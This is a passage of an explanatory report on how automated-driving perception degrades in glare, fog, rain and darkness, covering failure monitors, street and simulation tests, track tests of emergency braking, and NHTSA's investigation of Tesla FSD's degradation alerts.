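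Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is another possible warning, since they may give different answers when the evidence is weak. But running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. There is also no disagreement to detect if all five miss the same car, as the earlier results on error consistency suggest they often will.

Different sensors tend to miss different objects. Suppose glare hides 30% of vehicles from the camera and the radar independently misses 5%. Both then miss only 1.5% of vehicles, and comparing their detections can expose the other 28.5% that the camera missed. The comparison needs to allow for normal differences between the sensors, or every radar echo from a roadside sign would look like a vehicle the camera had missed.

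Park and colleagues' reliability map uses a similar comparison, but they tested it for weighting the camera, not as an alarm, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that installing extra sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost.

A system can check its perception by comparing successive frames, which needs no extra sensor. A car that the tracker placed 40 metres ahead cannot vanish in a tenth of a second, so a missing detection there suggests a perception failure. The check works only if the system has detected the vehicle at least once. A stationary car that it has never detected causes no disagreement between frames.

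### Networks trained on the detector's errors

A more direct method is to train a second network to recognise when the detector makes a mistake. Researchers run the detector on labelled images and mark the frames in which it missed an object. The second network learns to predict those marks from the detector's internal features. It can flag a frame even though the detector drew no box around the missed object, because the features cover the whole scene.

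Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a monitor to flag frames in which a camera detector had missed something. On BDD100K, it failed to flag 13% of the frames in which DETR had missed something and 3% of those in which Faster R-CNN had. The 3% figure alone doesn't show that the monitor works well, because a monitor that flagged every frame would score 0%.

Keser and Knoll give no false-alarm rate, but they report an F1 score of 0.81 for Faster R-CNN. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the score is for detecting failing frames, about 69% of the alarms were correct. If two thirds of the frames contained a missed object, an alarm on every frame would reach nearly the same F1. The AUROC of 0.72 is better evidence that the monitor can distinguish failing frames from the rest, though not reliably.

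The lidar monitor TRIM, whose developers also tested the confidence alarm, reaches an AUROC of 0.704 using four successive frames, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. The test set contains 6,019 frames, 918 of them failing. The alarm counts in the table are calculated from the reported rates.

| Failing frames caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
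| 50% | 24% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

Perception fails in 15% of all frames, so an alarm at the 90% setting raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 20%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as one input among several, not as an alarm by itself.

They also trained it to predict misses in later frames. The AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. These scores do not measure warning time, because a vehicle that the detector is already missing may remain undetected. To measure it, the researchers would have to count only new failures and record how long before each one the alarm began.

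Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor did much better on everyday photographs, with an AUROC of 0.93. It compares the features of the YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. The team set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had missed nobody. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images.

But in bad weather, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The threshold came from everyday photographs, so the false-alarm rate in bad weather may not be 5%. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, and the team has not measured how much delay this adds.

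Trained monitors may also work less well on kinds of degradation missing from their training data. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts how a detector will perform on degraded images and adjusts its detection threshold accordingly. On images with glass blur, the adjustment raised the detector's performance score by 0.066 when the training data included that blur and by 0.032 when it did not. In fog, the adjustment made results slightly worse even when the training data included foggy images, because it lowered the threshold too far and the extra false detections outweighed the additional objects found.

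### False alerts and silent failures

Even an accurate monitor can produce many false alerts if degraded perception is rare. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 hours, or 60,000 one-minute windows, and its perception is degraded in 600 of them. If the monitor detects 90% of the degraded windows, it gives 540 true alerts and misses 60 windows, which are silent failures. If it also raises an alert in 1% of the other 59,400 windows, it gives 594 false alerts, or about one every 1.7 hours. More than half of all its alerts are then false.

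The share of alerts that are false depends strongly on how common degradation is. With only 60 degraded windows, the same monitor would give 54 true alerts and 599 false ones, so 92% of its alerts would be false. Testing on a set in which half the images are degraded does not reveal this problem.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but lets more failures pass unnoticed. The next table assumes that the monitor's readings are normally distributed, as in the earlier detection example, and that the averages for good and degraded windows are 3.61 standard deviations apart.

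| False-alarm rate | Degraded windows caught | True alerts | False alerts | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 585 | 2,970 | 15 |
| 1% | 90% | 540 | 594 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 419 | 59 | 181 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 273 | 6 | 327 |

Moving from the 1% to the 0.1% setting removes 535 false alerts and adds 121 silent failures. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each does. If a silent failure does as much harm as ten false alerts, the 1% setting is the best of the four. If it does as much harm as a hundred, the 5% setting is best, despite its three false alerts an hour. A false alert does little harm if the car responds by slightly increasing its following distance, but much more if the car stops unnecessarily on a motorway.

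Drivers may stop responding to a system that is often wrong, so the harm from a false alert includes the true alerts that a driver later ignores. Zimmermann and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and give it as a reason to warn about likely misses rather than every unfamiliar image.

The rates in these tables apply to one-minute windows, while most of the studies above report rates for single images. At 20 images a second, a monitor checks 1,200 images a minute. If its errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per minute would allow only about one false alarm in 120,000 images. Errors in neighbouring images are usually related, so the requirement is less strict, but a false-alarm rate of 5% per image is still far too high if every alarm triggers an alert.

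A monitor can suppress brief false alarms by waiting until the signal persists, but the delay leaves less time to respond. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. A monitor that starts counting at the first miss and waits one second before raising an alert would leave the car or driver 0.4 seconds to respond.

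## Driving tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads

When a system runs on a recording, its mistakes don't change the images that follow. If it steers towards the kerb, the next image still shows the view from the middle of the lane, where the person who made the recording drove. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs steer the vehicle, so one wrong command changes the images and commands that come after it.

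### How errors build up or cancel out

Suppose a steering system pulls the car 10 centimetres to the right every second, but also corrects a share k of the car's offset from the centre of the lane. If y is the offset in centimetres, one second later it is

y_next = (1 − k)·y + 10,

and over time it settles at 10/k. With k = 0.5, the car ends up 20 centimetres from the centre. If glare hides the edge of the road and k falls to 0.1, it ends up a metre away. With k = 0, it drifts until it hits something.

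These three cases look the same in a recording made near the centre of the lane. Because y is close to zero there, there is almost nothing to correct, and the test shows the same small pull in all three.

Closed-loop driving can also make errors harmless, so a large error on a recording doesn't necessarily lead to a failure on the road. Steering commands that are too far left in one frame and too far right in the next largely cancel, because a car can't change direction 30 times a second. An object that a detector misses at 40 metres may be easy to detect at 30 metres.

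### The same perturbations on recordings and on a street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied the same artificial corruptions to recordings and to live sensor data from a moving car. They used 72 corruptions, 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar points. The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 km/h along a public street with curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked its lane.

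They tested two driving systems separately. The camera system is a neural network with eight main layers that turns each image directly into a steering command. It was trained on about 292,000 images from 150 drives on the same street. The lidar system removes the points on the ground, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each one. A planner then chooses a path around the boxes.

The first stage used a 128-second recording from a cloudy day. For the camera, the team measured how far each perturbation moved the steering command from the one for the unaltered image. For the lidar, they measured the share of the original boxes that the system still found.

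The second stage replayed recorded data on the car's own computer to check whether the software could alter the data fast enough for live driving. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 milliseconds for a set of lidar points. Adding artificial fog took 288 milliseconds per image, and one snow simulation took about 36 seconds per set of lidar points. Artificial fog and rain for the camera were too slow, so the team did not use them on the street. The team wrote simpler, faster simulations of fog, rain and snow for the lidar.

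On the street, they started each perturbation at its highest level and lowered it by one level after every failure. The table shows some of the camera results. The second column shows the steering error on the recording as a typical steering-wheel angle, converted from the mean squared error averaged over the five severity levels.

| Perturbation | Typical steering error on the recording | Highest level completed on the street | Result at level 5 |
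|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 93° | 1 | steering too erratic to start |
| Sun glare | 65° | 2 | understeer |
| Raindrops | 51° | 5 | finished |
| Equalised brightness | 46° | 5 | finished |
| Darkening | 43° | 4 | understeer |
| Glass blur | 27° | 2 | oversteer |
| Snow | 26° | 5 | finished |
| High-pass filter | 18° | 4 | collision |

The car finished the route with sun glare added at level 2. At levels 3, 4 and 5, it turned too little in a curve about halfway along and drifted outwards. With darkening instead of glare, it failed only at the highest level.

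The high-pass filter, which removes an image's broadest patterns, had little effect on the recording, but at level 5 the car collided with an obstacle after 96% of the route. Raindrops and equalised brightness caused much larger errors on the recording, but the car finished the route at the highest level of each. Glass blur and snow caused almost the same error on the recording but had opposite results on the street.

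The car's distance from its reference path gave little warning of some failures. In the glare runs that failed, this distance averaged 0.95 metres, compared with 0.83 metres in the run the car completed. With the high-pass filter, it averaged 0.80 metres before the collision and 0.83 metres in the completed run. These averages exclude the last 5 metres before each failure, which the car covers in 0.9 seconds at 20 km/h. A degradation monitor relying on this average would therefore have had about a second to react.

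Across all the camera tests, error on the recording and failure rate on the street had a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Recordings are therefore somewhat useful for choosing what to test on the road. None of the five worst cases on the recording were among the five worst on the street, but this is limited evidence of a mismatch because the 119 street runs provide only about one run per combination of perturbation and level. Most failure rates must therefore be either 0 or 100%, so many cases tie for worst, and a single run can succeed or fail by luck.

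### Parked cars that vanish and reappear

Most of the lidar failures were collisions. The share of boxes that the system kept on the recording again poorly predicted which perturbations caused them.

| Lidar perturbation | Boxes still found on the recording | Strongest of three levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | mildest |
| Random thinning of points | 74% | strongest |
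| Fewer laser beams | 75% | mildest |
| Fog | 77% | none |
| Strong sunlight | 79% | mildest |
| Rain | 91% | none |
| Scattered false readings (impulse noise) | 96% | none |

Rain removed only 9% of the boxes on average, but the car failed at every level of rain. Random thinning removed 26%, and the car still completed the test at the strongest level.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what they observed during the drives: vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's output for one or more frames. One short gap at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a collision. Repeated gaps can also keep the planner from settling on a path, because the path bends around a parked car only while the system detects it. A car that keeps switching between going around and going straight may follow a line in between, which can lead into the parked car's rear corner.

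A threshold can produce this flicker. Suppose the software needs at least 10 points to form a cluster, and the number of points from a parked car varies at random from frame to frame. If the average is 20 points, the software misses the car in 0.5% of frames. This rises to 24% with an average of 12 points and 72% with an average of 8. When the average is near the threshold, the box around the car appears and disappears several times a second, even though the average hardly changes.

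A tracker can bridge gaps of a few frames, but this lidar delivered only five frames a second, so three missed frames last 0.6 seconds, during which the car moves 3.3 metres.

The evidence that flicker caused the failures is suggestive. In several failed runs, the car strayed farther from its path than in the completed run. With one kind of noise, it was an average of 4.85 metres off its path before the failure, compared with 2.77 metres in the completed run. However, the team did not count the gaps, and they reported that the system detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of cases only for completed runs. The perturbations may also exaggerate flicker. The faster versions of fog, rain and snow remove points at random in every frame, whereas a real fog bank changes slowly and might cause fewer but longer gaps.

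Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the camera system tended to react abruptly and the lidar system more gradually. Lidar detection on the recording fits this conclusion, but the drives fit it less well, because fog and rain ended every lidar run at every level. The camera system also turns images directly into steering, while the lidar system has a separate planner, so the comparison can't show whether the sensor or the design explains the different reactions.

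### Real glare, rain and mud

The team then retrained the camera network on the original training images plus one perturbed copy of each, with the perturbation and severity chosen at random. Both networks drove the full 450-metre street three times in each of five conditions, without any artificial perturbation.

The original network finished all three runs in normal conditions, one of three on a wet road, and none of nine with mud on the windscreen, low sun or raindrops. In low sun, all three runs ended in a collision, after 13%, 14% and 67% of the route. The retrained network finished all 15 of its runs, and in normal conditions it stayed slightly closer to the reference path than the original.

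One network failed all nine runs in sun, mud and raindrops and the other succeeded in all nine. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three runs per condition. The result fits the earlier experiments in which varied corruption of the training images improved accuracy on other corruptions. The team did not train a third network on an equal number of extra ordinary images, so some of the gain could come from more training.

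The raindrop results show the risk of relying on artificial tests. The original network finished its route with artificial drops at the highest level, but with real drops on the windscreen it failed on all three attempts, after 35–61% of the distance. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the artificial test used a shorter route and the weather and parked cars had changed, but the artificial test alone would have led people to expect the network to cope with rain.

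The study used one car on one street, at a speed that leaves a few metres for stopping. The networks were trained on the same street, but in a different season. The camera network follows a 2016 design and the lidar system recognises objects only as clusters of points, so neither resembles the large multi-camera networks in current cars. The study shows that tests on recordings and closed-loop driving can disagree in both directions. How often they disagree for a current production system is unknown.

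### A stop sign in simulated fog and low sun

Simulation allows tests in far more combinations of weather than street driving does. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the driving simulator CARLA to run about 2,000 approaches to a stop sign at 48 km/h (30 mph). The simulated car keeps the same speed regardless of the detectors' output, so the test isn't closed-loop. Unlike most image tests, though, it follows one object over a whole approach.

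Five detectors, including YOLOv8 and DETR, each gave the sign a score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.20 counted as zero. The researchers took the average as the system's confidence and the standard deviation as a measure of how much the detectors disagreed. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. In metres, that distance is

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

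where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75, typical of dry asphalt, it comes to about 26 metres. With a friction of 0.25 on a wet road it is 51 metres. Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road value in all their simulations, including those with heavy rain, so a pass in rain could still mean stopping too late.

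The first 972 scenarios combined three values each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of sign obstruction. Fog density was 0, 33 or 67% on the simulator's scale, which has no stated equivalent in metres of visibility. The sun was 57 or 23 degrees above the horizon or 10 degrees below it. Another 1,056 scenarios covered the simulator's full range, with fog up to 100% and the sun anywhere from straight overhead to straight below.

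Fog density and the height of the sun mattered most among the weather settings. The lowest sun in the first set is below the horizon, so the result for sun height mainly reflects darkness and gives little evidence about glare.

The most striking changes occurred over short distances. In one scenario, the team altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture and set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. The average score fell from 0.82 at 20 metres to 0.40 at 17 metres, a distance the car covers in 0.22 seconds. The score did not stay above 0.75 until the car was about 8 metres away. A planner that started to brake at 20 metres and released the brakes at 17 would lose distance it could not recover.

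The altered sign was probably the main cause of the low scores in this case, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as severe sun glare. They conclude that even small changes in the sun's height can have profound effects, but the scores were similar in their comparison case, which had the same sign and the sun at 75 degrees in a clear sky. There, the average score was again 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose and then fell to about 0.4 at 17 metres, and recovered for good at about 8 metres. Dense fog made a larger difference. With the same sign, 71% fog and the sun at 10 degrees, the score at the stopping distance was 0.02.

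Two drives with a real car add some support. In both, a human drove towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. In the slower drive, planned for 16 km/h (10 mph), the average score rose above 0.75 at 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before recovering. At 40 km/h, the score stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

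At 40 km/h, the five detectors also agreed closely while all missing the sign, so a monitor based on disagreement would have reported no problem, as the earlier results on shared errors suggest. Both drives tested a partly hidden sign, not bad weather. They confirm that scores can jump on a real road, but they don't test the simulated effects of fog and sun. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's weather is simplified and that its images lack motion blur. The detectors had been trained on everyday photographs, not on driving scenes or simulated ones.

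### Production cars in darkness and rain

Track tests measure whether the car hits something, which is the outcome that matters most. Most of the recent ones concern pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car if it is about to hit a person and the driver doesn't react.

For *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring club AAA drove four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. At night, the cars avoided a collision in 60% of the runs. In AAA's 2019 test, Digital Trends reported, none of four cars reacted to the dummy at night. Both tests used the same model lines (Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3), so the improvement is substantial.

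The overall figure of 60% isn't a very good guide to how any one car performed. According to Carscoops, the Camry avoided every collision at night. If each car had the same number of runs, the other three avoided only about 47% of collisions on average.

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, found an even wider spread. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Three cars from model year 2023 approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h in trials that varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The same test conditions were mostly outside the operating envelopes of the Mazda and Honda but well inside the Subaru's.

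High beams helped both of the weaker systems. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the CX-5's average reduction in speed from 30% to 68%, which corresponds to an impact at about 13 km/h instead of 28. The CR-V didn't slow at all with low beams but slowed by 40% with high beams. These changes are consistent with a detector that gradually gains signal, although the averages could also come from a mixture of full stops and runs without braking.

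The effect of clothing was less consistent. When the dummy wore reflective strips placed to highlight human movement, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed down. The strips reflect more of the headlights' light back towards the car, so a lack of light is an unlikely cause. A detector may not recognise bright strips on a dark body as a person if its training data included few examples. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the hardware is insufficient or the algorithms are "too brittle" for the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. A year later, AAA also found that high-visibility clothing at night improved the response in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others. In daylight, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy dressed this way.

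Good marks in one night test don't guarantee good performance in another. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in the institute's regular night test (IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*). In the first round of that test in 2022, 11 of 23 vehicles earned one of the top two grades at night, compared with 19 in daylight (IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*). Fortune (2022) reported that only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided a collision at every speed and with every headlight setting.

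The main track test of rain in this report dates from 2021, when AAA tested four crossovers that Semiconductor Engineering describes as popular models with emergency braking and lane keeping. Engineers mounted a tank, a pump and a nozzle in each car to spray water on the windscreen as the car approached a stationary vehicle. The cars collided in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. In the lane-keeping tests, they left their lane 69% of the time.

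The increase with speed can occur even if the camera works as well at 56 km/h as at 40 km/h. With the brakes assumed in the first section's stopping example, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 28 metres from 56 km/h. If water on the windscreen shortens the detection distance to 20 metres, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h.

Spraying the windscreen blurs the view of a camera behind it but puts no rain between the car and the obstacle, so the test probably understates rain's effect on long-range vision. The spray also leaves a radar in the bumper dry. These track tests cover darkness or water but not low sun, so the most direct evidence on real glare is still the three failed and three successful drives of one small network on one street.

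## Crashes and defect investigations involving reduced visibility

None of these track tests included a low sun, but some customers' cars have crashed in those conditions on public roads. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating such crashes in Teslas running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The agency is examining whether FSD detects that its cameras can no longer make out the road ahead, and whether it alerts the driver in time.

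### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. Tesla had reported all four under a standing order that covers every carmaker. According to Krisher's *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), a 2021 Model Y killed the pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

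On 18 March 2026 the agency closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says this step means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. It isn't a finding that a defect exists. The agency issued two summaries that day, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The closing summary counts nine crashes, still with one death. The opening summary raises the number of cars equipped with FSD to 3,203,754 because it adds newer model years, so the increase doesn't measure how often the system fails.

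The agency also changed its description of the suspected defect between the two stages. In 2024 it described a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it described a failure of the "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer description, Tesla could conceivably fix the defect by warning the driver early enough, without making FSD detect anything farther away in fog.

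### Alerts immediately before the crash

Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's closing summary, Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the monitor again missed the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many there were.

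Comparing successive frames could have revealed that FSD had lost track of a vehicle, but not that it had never detected one. The summaries don't give the number of crashes of each kind.

They also don't define "immediately before" in seconds, and a few seconds matter a great deal. Suppose a car is doing 90 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after an alert, slowing by 6 metres per second each second. An alert four seconds before the car would reach the vehicle lets it stop about 10 metres short. With three seconds' notice, the car hits the vehicle at 48 km/h, and with two seconds' notice at about 78 km/h. An alert in the last 1.5 seconds makes no difference to the impact. A driver who is looking away would need more time.

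The findings are fairly strong evidence of silent failure, because the agency compared what happened on the road with what the system reported, but they are poor evidence of whether perception degraded gradually or abruptly. A vehicle can disappear from the system's output after contrast fades slowly or after the image suddenly saturates, and the last seconds before the crash may look the same in both cases.

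### Tesla's photon-counting claim and its update

Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described what it calls "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare.

If the term means that the neural network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, the idea has some merit, because ordinary image processing can discard faint differences in very bright areas. But raw readings can't restore saturated pixels or remove the noise that scattered light adds. Tesla's claim also covers only glare, not fog or dust. A convincing test would compare how far away the system detects a vehicle in glare with and without the new capability, on the same road and at the same sun angle.

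Tesla also began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Tesla concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine incidents had it been installed at the time. This doesn't mean the update would have prevented them, since it might only have given an earlier alert that the driver still missed. Three in nine can't be used as the update's detection rate, though Jalopnik calls it a failing grade, because all nine cases ended in a crash and so exclude drives on which the old monitor had already worked. The sample is also so small that, even if it were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 70%. Tesla had reasons to prefer both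 a higher and a lower number, since a higher one would make the update look more effective but would also suggest that the earlier version was defective.

The agency is not satisfied that the update solved the problem. It is concerned about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related but that it has not added to the nine.

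### What investigators want measured

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla the information request mentioned earlier, which has 24 numbered parts. The following table lists the measurements in the request that are most directly relevant to degradation and why each would be useful.

| What NHTSA asks for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car could still stop in time |
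| Accuracy of relative speed in the same conditions | Whether it could still follow another vehicle safely |
| Time from an obstruction coming into view to recognition, and the times to the alert and disengagement | How long the driver had to respond |
| True and false alarms, missed cases and correct silences, with the monitor's thresholds | The balance between silent failures and false alerts |
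| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the monitor's training and test data | Whether the monitor had seen enough of each condition |
| Alerts on each drive that ended in a crash, and the time from the last one to the crash | Whether the monitor or the alert failed |
| Monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024 | How much driving lies behind the crashes |

NHTSA asks for the alarm counts for two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The counts would be directly comparable if Tesla tested both versions on the same recordings. The agency also asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting. The question is sensible because a monitor trained on one kind of image may misjudge another.

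For each crash, Tesla must classify the alerts as visual, visual with a sound, or not presented to the driver. The third category could help locate the fault. If the car logged a degraded camera but did not alert the driver, the monitor worked and the fault lies in the decision about when to alert. If the car did not log the degradation either, the monitor missed the problem.

In defining a relevant crash, the agency counts FSD as engaged if it was active at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this rule, the statistics would omit crashes in which the system detected the danger late and handed over control two seconds before impact. Evidence of reduced visibility can come from the car's own detection, a later assessment or a customer's allegation. If only the car's own detection counted, the statistics would omit every crash in which the car failed to detect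 that visibility was reduced.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red with a chime to yellow with no chime. Drivers have to be looking at the display to notice a silent alert, so it is likely to work less well for someone looking at a phone or out of the side window. The change could be justified if the old alert sounded so often in conditions FSD could handle that it caused alarm fatigue. NHTSA also asks for the metrics and studies behind the decision and for any tests of how well drivers recognised the new alert. Without them, one can't tell whether the change made drivers safer.

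A related request covers every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Tesla must give the error counts and describe any trade-offs, including changes in the rate of missed detections. If Tesla reduced these errors by raising a threshold, silent failures may have become more common.

NHTSA is particularly interested in an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only driving and to changes in the monitor. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla measured or concluded. NHTSA also asks for Tesla's reduced-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 move to cameras alone, and for any comparisons between versions of the system. If Tesla has such comparisons, they could come close to the experiment that the dispute over camera-only driving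 still lacks.

The last group of questions concerns what drivers believe, and in it the agency quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each matches the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities. One is a reply by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to a post that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Taken literally, this means that the system's operational design domain has no weather limit. Nine crashes can't show how far the actual operating envelope falls short of this, but drivers who believe the statement have little reason to take over when fog appears.

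### The state of the investigation

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks for eight of the 24 parts, and NHTSA agreed the next day, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Those eight parts, now due on 23 September, include the ones on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the records of individual crashes, the list of driver alerts and the changes meant to reduce needless braking. The answers on detection distances, the delays before an alert, the monitor's error counts and the reasons for the yellow alert were still due on 12 August. It is unclear whether Tesla met either deadline.

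The public may not learn the answers even if Tesla has sent them. Earlier in the investigation, Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction.

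The engineering analysis appears to be still open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes it in the present tense and lists no recall or closure. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) recounts an earlier case, in which an engineering analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, preceded a recall in December 2023. The recall covered about 2.03 million cars, and Tesla used a software update to make the alerts more prominent. In April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had crashed. A recall in the present case would therefore need its own evidence that drivers then get their warnings in time.

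### Other field cases

In May 2023 the agency also began investigating the opposite error, automatic emergency braking with no obstacle on the road, in certain Freightliner lorries. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints, some about lorries that came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Truck drivers commenting on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles also described false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. Those comments are not part of the Freightliner case, and Land Line doesn't say what caused the braking in that case. The comments about shadows do suggest that ordinary changes in light can produce false detections as well as missed ones.

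A driver notices at once when a lorry brakes for no reason, but not when FSD silently stops detecting vehicles while the road happens to be clear. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) shows that the engineering analysis of FSD opened with no owner complaints attached. A low number of complaints is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for silent failures than for false braking.

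Reduced visibility may have contributed to crashes in an earlier investigation of Autopilot, but nobody measured its effect. The investigation began in 2021 with 11 crashes into stopped emergency vehicles, at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Bright flashing lights at night can saturate part of an image and leave the rest dark. But Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Krisher that the investigation had not looked at why the cars failed to detect the vehicles and stop, and had instead put the responsibility on the driver. By the end, the agency had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot and 14 deaths, but these cases are little help in determining whether glare, darkness or something else made the cameras fail.

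A robotaxi has to respond to poor visibility without a driver's help. Tesla's Cybercab, which usually has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the car's guide for emergency services lists moderate rain, fog and snow among its operating conditions. The word "moderate" alone does not specify how many metres of visibility the car needs. NHTSA's separate inquiry concerns the Cybercab's compliance with vehicle standards, so it may not examine whether the car recognises when visibility is too poor and stops safely.

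### Missing mileage, logs and uneventful drives

Calculating a rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven in similar conditions. If FSD covered a billion miles in the period, 1% of them in reduced visibility, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles of poor visibility. If the share were 5%, the rate would be 0.18. NHTSA requested mileage by month, driving mode and car model but not by visibility, so the data would not show which rate is closer to the true one. Chance adds further uncertainty, since nine observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about four to 17 over the same distance.

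Glare and fog make human drivers crash too, so crash rates should also be compared with those of people driving similar cars on similar roads in the same weather. Electrek (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study which found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed at a significantly lower rate over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers did. But that rate is an average over all conditions. A service could have a very good average and still do badly in fog if only a small part of its mileage is foggy.

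The count is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency also opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the company's own figures, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office.

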